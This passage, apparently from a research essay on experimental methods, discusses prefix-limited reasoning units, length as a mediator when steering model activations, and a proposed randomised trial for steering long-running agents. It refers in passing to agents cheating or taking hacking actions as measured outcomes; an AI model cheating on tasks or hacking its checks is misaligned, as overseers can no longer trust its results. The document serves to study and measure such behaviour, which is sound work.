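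The 178 units each paired one of 89 problems with one of two models. A unit counted as "prefix-limited" if at least 75% of continuations succeeded, their success rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than that of fresh attempts, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens did not reach 75%. Only one unit qualified. Continuing from its first 896 tokens raised the success rate by 75 points over fresh attempts with 1,920 tokens. Two other units had an advantage of at least 50 points, but fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens solved them too.

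The evidence doesn't show that such cases are as rare as 1 in 178. Only 51 of the 178 units could show a solution emerging partway, because the models left 84 unsolved and could solve another 43 from the first 16 tokens or fewer. Also, a model with a true success rate of 50% will succeed in exactly three of four attempts, and so reach the 75% threshold, a quarter of the time.

Bulut examined 13 units in which Ministral-3 reached the 75% threshold only at the last cut. In the nine with an exact match for total tokens, continuing from the earlier reasoning always beat restarting, by a median of 31 points. But restarting with a larger budget reached the threshold in 11 of the 13, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens and was seldom needed to reach a solution.

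Unlike these solutions, an agent's partial run includes edited files and opened pages. These may be more useful than partial reasoning, or they may contain damage that is hard to undo. The same control would still apply. If a researcher steers an agent at turn 40 and then allows another 40 turns, a fresh run used for comparison needs 80 turns.

### Direct effects and effects through length

Randomising an internal feature does not randomise later variables, such as trajectory length, that the feature may affect. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* that steering towards activations typical of the end of a solution shortens reasoning, while steering away from them prolongs it. Length is then a mediator, so comparing steered and unsteered runs measures the total effect of steering, including the part that passes through length.

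To isolate the direct effect, the researcher has to set length as well. Suppose an agent normally works for 20 turns, but works for 60 when a "calm" feature is high. The researcher randomises steering and, separately, makes each run last either 20 or 60 turns. The failure rates below are invented.

| | 20 turns | 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 70% | 40% |
| Steered | 60% | 30% |

When run length is not fixed, unsteered runs fail 70% of the time and steered runs fail 30% of the time, so steering has a total effect of 40 percentage points. With length fixed at either 20 or 60 turns, steering reduces failure by 10 points, which is the direct effect. The other 30 points come from working longer, and a higher turn limit with an instruction to keep going might produce the same reduction without changing the activations. If the direct effect differed between 20 and 60 turns, the split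 between direct and indirect effects would depend on which length the researcher held fixed.

Sorting the finished runs by length does not give the same answer, because final length is a collider and comparing runs of equal length undoes the balance that randomisation created. A common alternative is the mediation formula, which estimates the part of the effect that passes through length m as

Σₘ P(failure | not steered, m) × [P(m | steered) − P(m | not steered)].

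The mediation formula takes the failure rates of unsteered runs at each length and calculates how their overall failure rate would change if they had the lengths seen under steering. The formula is valid only if nothing else affects both length and failure. Task difficulty affects both, so the analyst would at least have to apply the formula separately to each task. It also fails for agents that stop when they succeed, because the outcome then determines the length.

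For some questions, researchers can avoid the problem by measuring early. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steered replies were much shorter than the unsteered ones used as a standard, so the comparison of activations covers only the first 50 tokens. An agent study could similarly record whether the next action after steering is a hack. This would measure the immediate effect but miss any effect that builds up over many turns.

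### Designing the trial

No study described here combines all these safeguards in a long-running agent, so the following design is a proposal. The researcher saves a run, including its files and other outside state, at a turn chosen in advance and makes several copies. The researcher then randomly assigns each copy to receive the feature's direction, one of many random directions of equal size, a related direction such as desperation, or no added vector. The copies share a task and a history, so any later difference between them comes from the assignment or from chance.

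All arms should have the same number of remaining turns and tokens, the same tools and the same stopping rule. Randomising the turn limit as well would separate the direct effect of changing the feature from the effect of working longer. The researcher could do the same for tool use, for instance by setting the same limit on test runs in randomly chosen copies from every arm.

The doses should include one as large as the feature's natural variation, although this takes a lot of computation. Detecting a rise in cheating from 41% to 47% with 80% power takes about 1,070 runs per arm. The runs that Meek and colleagues analysed took about three hours each on one processor, so at that rate two arms would need roughly 6,400 processor-hours. The runs should also cover many tasks, since thousands of runs on one task cannot show whether the effect extends to others.

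The report should give the share of all assigned runs that had failed or cheated by each turn, along with run lengths and tool calls in every arm. The count must include runs that crash or exceed a time limit. Results for each random direction should be shown separately, because an average would hide one that triples the output. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) measures reasoning length only in runs that finish, but treats the failure rate as an equally important outcome. Steering towards longer answers can cause more failures, especially among the longest runs.

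If steering depends on a trigger, as with a cap, researchers should also run the monitor in every arm and randomly assign each run when the feature first crosses the threshold. Comparing runs that crossed it with runs that never did would bring back immortal time bias.
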